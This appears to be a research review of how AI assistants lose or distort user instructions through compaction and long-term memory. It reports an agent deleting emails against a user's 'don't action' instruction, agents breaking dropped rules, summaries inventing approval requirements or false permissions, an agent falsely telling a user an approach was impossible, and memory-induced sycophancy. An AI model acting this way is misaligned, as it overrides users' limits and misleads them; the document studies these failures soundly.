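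*PersistBench* (2026) calls this effect memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief sways an answer that should not depend on it. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports more sycophantic language for every simulated user when memory was on, but its prompt asked the model to play the user's friend, which would encourage such language even without memory.

Knowing about the user doesn't always make a model agree with them more. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented descriptions of the user's age, education and personality. The models generally offered more emotional validation, but when giving personal advice they also challenged the user's view of the problem more often than without the description. In debates, where the model's role was closer to a peer's, they became more open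 to the user's position. An assistant can therefore respond kindly to a worry about work without recording it as a fact about the employer.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) connects an assistant's agreement with a user to what it writes down. The researchers ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A simulated user made a questionable claim in one chat, and the agent then answered three questions in a second chat that the claim could affect. Only the agent's own notes carried over. In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and recommended cataloguing everything instead, which the agent noted as a preference. When later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent applied this view of the user's own approach to other people and told the clients to catalogue every item.

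The researchers counted the agent as giving the claim more authority than the user had in 38.8% of runs, and as dropping the claim's source in 25.0%. When the agent had agreed to remember or apply the claim, the rates were 75.2% and 53.5%. This is the most direct evidence that agents who agree to use a claim also tend to give it more authority. However, annotators looked for claims presented as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure, and in some tasks the user had already stated the claim as a fact or a procedure, so part of the 38.8% may be faithful recording. Such phrasing may also have made agents more likely both to comply and to write a firm note, so the comparison doesn't prove that agreeing causes agents to give the claim more authority.

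The user's phrasing affected what the agents saved. Hermes-Agent stored 74% of claims that the user presented as a note to keep but 23% of those presented as a passing opinion, and OpenClaw stored only 7% of the opinions. Agents would probably seldom save a remark like "I might look for a new job." Newer models also did better. With Hermes-Agent, later answers relied on the claim in 70.8% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Even so, across the newest models of four families, later answers relied on the claim in 40.8% of cases when the agent had saved it and 16.8% when it hadn't.

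### Readings that the user can reject

An assistant can still do more than repeat what the user said. In motivational interviewing, a widely used counselling method, counsellors use simple reflections, which stay close to the client's words, but they also deliberately add meaning with complex reflections, which guess at what lies behind those words. If a client says "I might look for a new job after the summer", the counsellor may reply "You feel you've outgrown this one." If the client answers "No, it's the commute", the wrong guess has brought out a reason that repetition might not have.

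The technique works because the client hears the guess at once, can reject it, and can expect the counsellor to drop it. A guess in an assistant's reply can meet those conditions, but one in a hidden summary or memory entry can't, because the user never sees it. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, even visible guesses were hard to reject. One user who doubted that the chatbot was sentient offered articles and other people's accounts as evidence, and the chatbot dismissed them.

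Corrections also work better before the system has stored anything. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' study conceded their mistake within the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0 and from 31.0% to 5.8% with MemOS. Mao and colleagues tested retractions made after the first chat, using one model, MiniMax-M3. When users took the claim back in conversation, Hermes-Agent's later reliance on it fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. When they asked the agent to edit its note, reliance fell to 30.3%. These users were withdrawing their own claims rather than correcting an assistant's interpretation, so the evidence is indirect. But it suggests an assistant should offer its interpretation while the user is still there to correct it.

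A model can ask instead of guessing. In a second experiment by Bila and colleagues, a correct structure earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 10. The model could ask one question per instruction, which lost it 5 points. If a guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. With Pia the natural assumption was always right, so a model should have stopped asking her. With Lisa it was right a third of the time, so guessing lost 3.3 points on average and asking was much better.

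The table shows the average number of questions each model asked per speaker and its overall accuracy. The last column follows from those figures and the scoring rules.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

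A model that built everything correctly, asked Lisa about every gap and never asked Pia would have scored 340. Questions improved accuracy, but Gemini asked so many that it finished with fewer points than GPT-5.1, which hardly asked any. None of the models adjusted much to the speaker, although GPT-5.1's confidence ratings had shown that it could tell the two speakers apart. People did adjust in an earlier version of the task. The 40 who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though their questions went unanswered. Each model's results come from only four sessions, and real users don't set a fixed penalty for interruptions.

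The same reasoning applies outside the game. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the inconvenience of the question. Suppose the assistant is about to write to a hiring manager and isn't sure whether the user would count that person as a recruiter. A message could reveal the job search to the user's employer, and a question takes a few seconds, so even a small doubt justifies asking. If the assistant is only acknowledging the instruction, it doesn't need to settle the point yet, so it's better to repeat the user's words.

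An assistant can also include a tentative guess when it asks a question. When an instruction in the block task left out the height of a blue stack, Gemini asked how many blocks it needed. GPT-5.1 asked the same question but added that the stack might match the green one beside it. A guess lets the user just agree, and it shows what the assistant would otherwise have assumed. But it could also lead a hurried user to accept something slightly wrong. The experiment didn't compare questions that include a guess with those that don't.

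Some evidence suggests that marking stored text as uncertain helps. When Bensal and colleagues told a model that its memories might be opinions or misconceptions rather than verified facts, sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 41.0% to 26.5%. Accuracy on a separate recall test slipped from 73.6% to 72.6%. Mao and colleagues told agents to treat every note as unverified, which reduced reliance on the claim from 36.3% to 27.8% in Hermes-Agent, a larger drop than editing the note produced. Both warnings covered the whole memory, including anything the user had stated plainly. Such a broad warning may make an assistant rely less on a guess about why the user wants to leave, but it could equally make it less likely to follow an instruction such as "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to". To avoid that, the assistant would have to mark its inferences individually and keep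 them separate from the user's instructions.

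## What is lost when a long conversation is summarised

An assistant can follow an instruction for hours and then lose it when the conversation grows too long and is compacted, leaving a summary as the assistant's main record of what the user asked for. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SemaClaw* that errors introduced this way are silent and that later work builds on them, because the original history is no longer there to correct them.

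### How compaction works

The software around the model starts compaction when the conversation nears the limit of the context window. If ℓ(H) is the length of the history H in tokens and L is the limit, compaction begins once

ℓ(H) ≥ αL,

where α is a fraction that the developer chooses. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and an α of 0.8, that point comes at about 102,000 tokens. Coding agents usually wait until the window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

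The software then has a model, usually the one already doing the work, summarise the history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of the prompts in use. Anthropic's default prompt includes the summary's purpose, which is to help the model continue making progress, and a request for "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but no mention of constraints. The Pi prompt, which the open-source agent OpenClaw uses, has fixed headings, including "Constraints & Preferences".

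Finally, the software replaces the history in the context window with the summary. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens shrank to an average of between 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of conversation. Truncation always loses an instruction from the start of a long conversation, while a summary keeps it only if the model treats it as still relevant.

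Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a side constraint, but it may then do the task wrongly. Suppose the user in the example spends a long session rewriting a CV. Work would stop at once if the summary left out the current draft, but leaving out "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to" would cause no problem until the assistant wrote to a recruiter.

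### An inbox cleared without permission

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the personal email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". She twice ordered it to stop, and when it didn't, she ran to her computer to kill the processes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that the agent had lost the instruction during compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks. A smaller test inbox may never have filled the context window.

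The explanation is Yue's own, so Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the failure. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool had no approval step, so this instruction was the only safeguard. After 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the conversation using the Pi prompt, and a scripted user sent a message such as "Keep going." The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

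No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. Five of the 20 summaries kept the constraint, and each summary was used to start five sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that started with the constraint and 28 of the 75 that started without it. The sessions aren't independent, since groups of five shared a summary, and the experiment had no control group that continued past the same point without compaction. But the difference is hard to explain unless the missing constraint mattered.

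Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one, the agent wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. These sessions started from the same summaries, at least one of which had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. A user's repeated instruction may therefore conflict with a summary that describes the forbidden action as the task.

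### How often side constraints survive

CONPACT, the test suite that Wang and colleagues built next, contains 15 side constraints of five types. They limit what the assistant may do, what information it may reveal, how it works, which of several acceptable options it picks, and what form its replies take. One forbids sending emails on the user's behalf, and another requires a web search before every answer.

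The researchers inserted each constraint into 50 long histories from each of three settings, which gave 750 tests per setting. Each chat history consisted of about 128 real ChatGPT conversations on similar topics, on average. Each tool-use history consisted of about seven agent sessions, and each research history was a single long search for information. The constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, after the words "For the rest of this session", except when the researchers were testing its placement or wording.

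Retention is the share of summaries from which a reader could still recover the constraint as an instruction:

retention = (1/N) Σ R(sⱼ, C(Hⱼ)),

where C(Hⱼ) is the summary of history Hⱼ, and R is 1 if it contains the constraint sⱼ and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-5.4 made these judgements. A person who rated 50 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts agreed with it every time.

Retention doesn't show whether the assistant goes on to obey, so the researchers also asked a model to choose between two responses, one of which broke the constraint. A model will often pick the right one by luck or habit. To correct for this, they defined

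effective retention = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none).

Effective retention is (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none), where each c is the share of the model's choices that comply with the constraint. The model has only the summary for c_summary, the full history without the constraint for c_none, and the summary followed by the constraint for c_restated. A value of 1 means that compaction lost none of the constraint's effect, and 0 means that the model behaved as if the user had never stated the constraint. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, the tool-use figures were 60.7% for c_summary, 46.1% for c_none and 98.4% for c_restated. Effective retention was therefore 14.6/52.3, or about 28%, although 36.3% of the summaries contained the constraint.

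The next table shows retention as a percentage. Recent-5 keeps only the last five turns, and LLMLingua-2 deletes the tokens that a small classifier scores as least useful.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent-5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
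| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues' headline figure of 17% is an average of 24 results from very different systems. The two methods that don't write summaries kept almost nothing, the open models that do write them averaged 9%, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4 mini had the best result in the table on research histories but did worse on chat than with the Anthropic prompt, so a compactor that works well on one kind of conversation can work less well on another.

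Summaries kept constraints more often when they came near the end of the history. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, summaries of tool-use histories kept 36% of constraints placed at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Shortening the histories to 50,000 tokens raised the first two figures to 59% and 70% but left the last at 81%. The distance between the constraint and the request for a summary therefore seems to matter more than crowding in the summary, which should have affected constraints at the end too.

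Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive summarisation. With the same model and prompt, marking a constraint as important raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3%. Repeating it also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions. Asking the summarising model to preserve every lasting constraint had a larger effect on chat histories, though most constraints were still lost. Retention there rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

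A model can also fail to follow a constraint when the conversation hasn't been compacted. When the model had the whole history, with the constraint in the first message, it made the compliant choice in only 59 to 71% of cases. With a summary followed by the constraint, it did so in at least 93%. In a test of six of the constraints where the model could write replies and call tools freely, it complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history, 31.8% with the summary, and 27.8% without the constraint at all. Adding the constraint after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%. A larger context window would postpone compaction, but it wouldn't make an early instruction as effective as one the model has just read.

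### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues therefore kept the user's constraints in a list separate from the summary. After every user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the user has given an instruction that should outlast the current request. Its input is the message, the assistant's previous reply and the constraints already on the list. The reply is included only to explain phrases such as "do that going forward". If the model finds a new constraint, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, with a short excerpt from the user's text as evidence. When the conversation is compacted, the software places the whole list after the summary.

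This extractor kept 93.7% of the constraints in tool-use histories, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. The extractor took at most 13 seconds to process the user messages in a history of 100,000 tokens, and it did not require retraining the main model. Constraints on actions, which probably matter most when an assistant can send or delete things, had the lowest retention of the five types, at 88.2%.

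However, the test suited the extractor, which is prompted to look for instructions that would still apply several turns later. The test constraints began with "For the rest of this session", and users rarely state the scope so clearly. The prompt also excludes doubtful cases and instructions that concern only the current task, so the extractor might miss "don't act until I tell you to" in a request to tidy an inbox. The retention figures count only the constraints that the model found, so they wouldn't fall if it also listed instructions meant to apply only once.

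Constraints can also be difficult to remove. "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to" expires when the user gives the go-ahead, but the extractor only adds new constraints and skips duplicates. Without a further step to remove old ones, the ban could stay on the list after the user has lifted it. The one-sentence version of a constraint is also a paraphrase, so it could change the user's meaning, although the evidence beside it includes some of the original words.

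### What real coding sessions lose

Salle and colleagues tested larger models on longer tasks. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, agents had to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Three rules against cheating appeared once, in the first message: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Another model, which agreed closely with a human rater, then checked every summary for each rule.

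On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a dropped rule can't easily come back. The GPT models summarised more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and dropped more rules each time, which probably explains part of the increase. An average of 2.73 rules were missing from GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries, 1.76 from GPT-5.4's and 0.51 from Claude Opus 4.6's. All three had instructions to keep constraints that should persist.

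The researchers also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated and that still applied when compaction began, and then judged whether the next summary preserved each one. About 81% survived. The other 51 were lost after a single compaction, an average of more than one per session. A second, stricter judge from another company put survival at 75.5%.

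Summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' specifications of what to build, 35.9% of their instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of their limits on what the agent should do or touch. An agent can often recover a specification by reading the code it has already written, but it can't recover an instruction to pause for review that way. The recruiter instruction resembles the two groups that summaries dropped most often, though nobody has run this test on personal assistants.

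Agents don't always break a rule that the summary dropped. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). On ProgramBench, they broke a rule in 0.6% of cases after the summary dropped it and 0.3% of cases after the summary kept it. Both differences could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction. The link between losing a rule and breaking it was much stronger in the inbox experiment, probably because the agent there had a reason to delete something at almost every step.

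### Saving the full history to a file

Compaction doesn't have to destroy the original conversation. In one method that Salle and colleagues compared, the software saved the entire history to a file before each compaction, and the summary included the file's location. This didn't improve task scores. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

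The scores had little room to show a benefit from the file, because the agents' work was already on disk as code and notes. They also measured success at the task, not whether the file helped agents keep to the rules. A more basic problem is that an agent that has forgotten a side constraint, such as the ban on contacting recruiters, has no particular reason to search the file for it. The agent can recover the constraint from a saved history, but something else has to prompt it to look.

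### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Wang and colleagues report that 17% of constraints survive compaction, and Salle and colleagues report 81%. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. All the constraints in Wang's CONPACT concern how the assistant should behave, whereas more than a third of those in Salle's coding sessions were product specifications. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because about 64% of the instructions on how to work survived in the coding sessions, which is still well above 17%.

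The models differed as well. Six of the eight compactors behind the 17% were either open models or methods that don't write summaries. The coding sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on stronger models. A supplementary test in CONPACT helps separate the effect of the models from that of the artificial histories. It uses 126 constraints, most of them prohibitions, that people had written in real requests to fix software. The histories came from agents that had worked under those constraints from the start. Weaker compactors still kept no more than 28.6% of the constraints, so natural material alone doesn't bring survival close to 64%.

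The results also depended on how the histories were built. A chat history in CONPACT joins over a hundred conversations, and the one constraint at the start is unrelated to most of what follows. In a real session, the constraint concerns the current work, and the user or the agent may mention it again. GPT-5.4 mini with the Pi prompt kept 98.0% of constraints in the research histories, most of which joined only two searches, but 6.7% in the chat histories, so even a fairly capable model can lose most constraints when the subject keeps changing.

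The two teams also gave their judges different rules. Wang and colleagues told theirs to be strict and look for a stated instruction, while Salle and colleagues also accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied. Nobody has applied both standards to the same summaries, so it is unknown how much this difference affected the results.

Neither figure is a general rate for AI assistants. The 81% is the better guide to a capable coding agent after one compaction, but it's too optimistic for instructions to wait. An ongoing conversation with a personal assistant that covers recipes, travel and a job search somewhat resembles the stitched chats, on which every compactor did poorly.

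### Permissions and verdicts that the summary adds

A summary can also introduce rules that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested small open models on invented office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, Qwen3-8B added an unsupported restriction to 1.2% of its summaries and gpt-oss-20b to 2.4%. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3% respectively. These are minimum figures, because the two AI models that confirmed the errors checked only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

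In one task, a manager approved the renaming of a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary recorded the approval but left out the withdrawal. Starting from that summary, the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, it never did. Across two sets of such summaries, the same replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Similarly, if a user says "Go ahead and write to recruiters" and then "Actually, wait", an assistant working from a summary that keeps only the first message could write to recruiters without permission.

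Chu's agents had less to go on than most assistants because they didn't see the original request again after compaction. Removing false restrictions from the summaries didn't reliably change how often the agent asked for confirmation, and the main planned test found no significant difference. In 46 of 64 cases of false restrictions from the development tasks, the agent had wondered in its reasoning whether it needed approval, and the summary then stated this guess as a requirement. Chu replaced a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval", with one explaining that only the rules or the user's request could require it. Unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks, while agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

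A summary can also change how settled a question appears. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which a user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to intercept the program's copy function and decided to use it, but the conversation was summarised before it had written any code. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the better approach was impossible.

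The researchers froze the session just before the compaction and ran it forward repeatedly from there. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in 13 of 35 with the default summary. Its decision appeared only in the model's private reasoning, which the summariser didn't receive. In 26 of the 35 summaries, the model stated flatly that an extension couldn't intercept the copy function, although the agent had already worked out that it could.

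Twelve of the agents doubted some other claim in these summaries and checked it, usually one about trailing spaces that a quick test could settle. But they tended to accept the verdict that the approach was impossible, and some described it as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no suitable method existed. So the wording affected which claims the agents checked, and they tended to check those that looked like details rather than conclusions.

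The wording doesn't account for the whole result. Among the Qwen runs, agents with a more negative summary weren't clearly more likely to abandon the plan, and several overturned a strongly negative verdict within a few dozen entries of the session log. A second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, abandoned the plan in all 20 runs with default summaries, and every summary described the investigation as finished. It kept to the plan in 14 of 20 runs with the researchers' own method, which preserved the agent's visible words and the user's messages verbatim. That method also differed from the summary in several other ways. All these runs started from a single session, so they can't show how common the problem is.

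Some of the agents that kept their full history raised the old doubts about the plan again, but each time they decided in its favour because their history still contained the reasons. The lost decision was the agent's, not the user's, but users change their minds in the same way. A user might worry aloud about leaving a job, talk it through, and decide to stay until the spring. If the summary keeps the worry and drops the decision, the assistant will reopen a question the user has already answered.

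## How long-term memory records what users said

Compaction affects one conversation, but long-term memory carries text about the user into conversations that may start months later. The stages of formation and evolution are what Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, call extraction and updating. Retrieval comes next, and the model then answers from the retrieved entries. For a dialogue D and a question q, this gives

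answer = A(R(U(E(D)), q), q),

where E, U and R stand for extraction, updating and retrieval, and A stands for the model that answers.

Each operation works on the output of the one before it, so a wrong answer doesn't show where the error began. Suppose the user has said "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to", but when they ask for help with a job search in October, the assistant writes to a recruiter. The system may never have stored the instruction, a later update may have overwritten it, or retrieval may have missed it. The model may also have had the instruction in its context window and not followed it.

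### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep memories

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short entries, called saved memories, which the model wrote during conversations. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and selects what to keep. In June 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system around that process. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT now combines information from many conversations and keeps revising the result.

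ChatGPT shows users a summary of its memory instead of the full contents. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* calls this summary a high-level view and warns that it may omit details that ChatGPT can still draw on. A user who reads the whole summary and finds no mistakes can't be sure that the memory has none. ChatGPT may also list sources below a response, such as a past chat, a file or an email, but the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. Because memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, something ChatGPT remembers about a user may come from a message that someone else wrote.

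Dreaming also rewrites memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This fixes a fault in the older list, where a plan could stay in the future tense for years. But the user may not have gone just because July has ended. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the update would replace an outdated entry with a false one. Updating the remark about a new job this way is riskier still, because the user never said that the search would happen, and in October the assistant can't safely conclude that it did.

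The redesign also changes how ChatGPT handles standing instructions. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* still advised people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always take into account. With the newer memory, ChatGPT selects which information is relevant to a response, so it could leave out the instruction about recruiters. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user who had relied on the old list as "a lightweight configuration layer" calls the change disruptive. Some users can still switch back to that list.

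To correct an error, users can tell ChatGPT about it, type a correction into the summary or highlight the wrong passage. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI says this only makes ChatGPT refer to the information less and doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the chat remains if the user deletes only the memory. To remove a detail completely, the user has to find and delete every copy, including those in files and connected apps.

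Anthropic also replaced Claude's memory system in 2026. The earlier version, which reached all users in March, extracted details after each chat and kept them as a running summary, according to Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* said that users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move to the new version could export their old memories until 9 September. Users can now see everything Claude remembers, arranged by topic, and edit or delete any of it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs.

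Claude's chats share this memory with Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating tasks. If Claude misrecords a remark in a chat, the error can therefore affect work it later does for the user. When asked, Claude can also search past conversations to find what the user typed.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini users can save facts about their life, work and preferences, or ask the assistant to look at past chats before it responds. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, reports that in March Google began calling the use of past chats "Memory" in its privacy notice. Gemini, too, now gives users a memory summary, which they can view and manage, according to a Google help page.

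None of these pages gives an error rate. OpenAI aims for ChatGPT's memory to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current, and it tests these aims by looking at ChatGPT's responses. But a response can be good even if it draws on a memory entry that overstates what the user said, as long as the question doesn't involve the overstated part.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

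Outside researchers could compare ChatGPT's older memory list with the conversations behind it because users could export both. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. Of the 80, 65 had memory entries, for a total of 2,050 entries. The data recorded each use of ChatGPT's memory tool, so the researchers could trace every entry to the message that triggered it.

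They searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found one in only 84 cases. ChatGPT had therefore saved 96% of the entries without a detected request. A word search can miss requests that users phrase differently. The phrases the researchers list are also all in English, although nearly half of the people with entries mainly used other languages. But a second study suggests that these limitations made little difference. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory records from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still found no request behind 95.4% of the records.

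These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. In June 2026 OpenAI defined saved memories as details that the user had "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", and wrote that the old system had relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." By October OpenAI had widened the definition to include details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. An entry saved unprompted can still be accurate, but a user who didn't ask for it has little reason to check its wording.

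Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and it classified about half (52%) as describing the user's state of mind. Among those entries, 73% contained a desire or preference, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. One recorded a fear of failure in "making major career decisions". GPT-4o classified what each entry was about, so the 52% doesn't measure how many of these desires and fears the users had actually expressed.

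The researchers had GPT-4o rate on the five-point scale how well the conversations supported each entry. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two of the researchers rated 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time.

The weakly supported group included "User likes Nirvana", an entry based on a request for "bands like Nirvana", which gives no sign that ChatGPT guessed. Another entry in that group came from a user who had asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting". It recorded that the occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand", which does not show who chose the job. The user's message did not mention that job, so ChatGPT probably supplied it.

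The weakly supported and unsupported entries make up 9% of the total, or about 185 entries, which is nearly three for each person who had any. The true number may be lower, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files users had uploaded. For example, it rated one user's name as unsupported when the name had probably come from a document attached to a request for a cover letter.

GPT-4o's ratings could also be too generous because its evidence included earlier memory entries as well as the user's messages, so a new entry that repeated an old mistake could count as supported. The effect seems to have been small. The average rating was 4.11 out of 5 with only the user's messages from the same conversation, and 4.25 with the full history, including earlier entries.

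### What the 84% figure measures

Dash and colleagues give a different number in their abstract, where they describe 84% of the memories as "directly grounded in user context". To get this figure, they calculated the share of each entry's words that also appeared in the user's history and averaged the shares, rather than using the five-point ratings. The result depends heavily on how much text they compared each entry with.

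| Text compared with the entry | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier entries from that conversation | 70% |
| The full history, including entries from past conversations | 84% |

Only the 47% and 63% figures are based on comparing an entry with the user's words alone. The other two comparisons include text that ChatGPT wrote, so an entry can score well by resembling an earlier entry. Overlap also tends to rise with the length of the history, because common words are almost certain to appear somewhere in a long one.

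Word overlap is also a poor measure of faithfulness. Suppose a user says, "I might look for a new job after the summer. Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to." The entry "Contact recruiters after the summer" would score 100%, because the user said every word in it, although it reverses the instruction. "The user will look for a new job after the summer" would score 82%, with 9 of its 11 words matching. A fair paraphrase, "The user is considering changing employers in the autumn", would score 22%.

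For the same reason, the 47% doesn't mean more than half of the content was invented. ChatGPT may have reworded what the user said, or drawn on something from a few messages earlier. The ratings are the better guide to faithfulness because they at least reflect meaning.

Neither measure deals well with how long a statement remains true. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, citing an entry stating that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The present tense would make that entry sound current long after the cough had gone. But they don't count how often this happened, and without the original message, readers can't tell whether "persistent" was ChatGPT's word or the user's.

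Either study will be harder to repeat on ChatGPT's current memory. Zaman and Hoque report that, to their knowledge, the data users can export no longer contains memory entries.

### A test with a known right answer

Dash and colleagues could check only what ChatGPT had saved, because real conversations don't come with a list of what an assistant should remember. Chen and colleagues could also measure what a memory system failed to save, because they invented the users. Their benchmark, HaluMem (November 2025, revised January 2026), follows 20 fictional people whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over the years. The researchers planned these events first, wrote 14,948 reference entries for what a memory system should store, and then had conversations generated around them. Human annotators checked more than half of the conversations and judged 95.7% of the material correct.

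One character, a health consultant called Martin, tells the assistant that it's "becoming increasingly clear that I need to make a change" in his career. A reference entry from the same day records that he "is considering a career change". Even the reference answers are paraphrases, and this one expresses less certainty than Martin did.

The benchmark comes in two lengths. In the medium version, each user's history runs to about 160,000 tokens. The long version adds unrelated questions on mathematics and general knowledge, which bring it to about a million. Three of the measures apply to extraction:

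recall = N_correct / N_should

accuracy = (1/N_extracted) Σ sⱼ

false-memory resistance = N_ignored / N_distractors

Recall is the share of reference entries that the system extracted correctly. Accuracy is the average score of the entries it stored, where the score sⱼ is 1 if the conversation fully supports entry j, 0.5 if it supports only part of the entry, and 0 if it supports none of it. GPT-4o did the scoring.

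False-memory resistance is a memory system's ability to avoid storing distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user replies by mentioning "Linda and Joseph", but the memory system stores Mark, recording the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user. Tracking who said what would help a system avoid this error.

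The accuracy score can miss such errors because Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to accept support from anywhere in the dialogue, including the assistant's turns. An entry about Mark could count as accurate even if only the assistant's turns supported it, so the benchmark needs a separate measure of resistance.

### Recall against resistance

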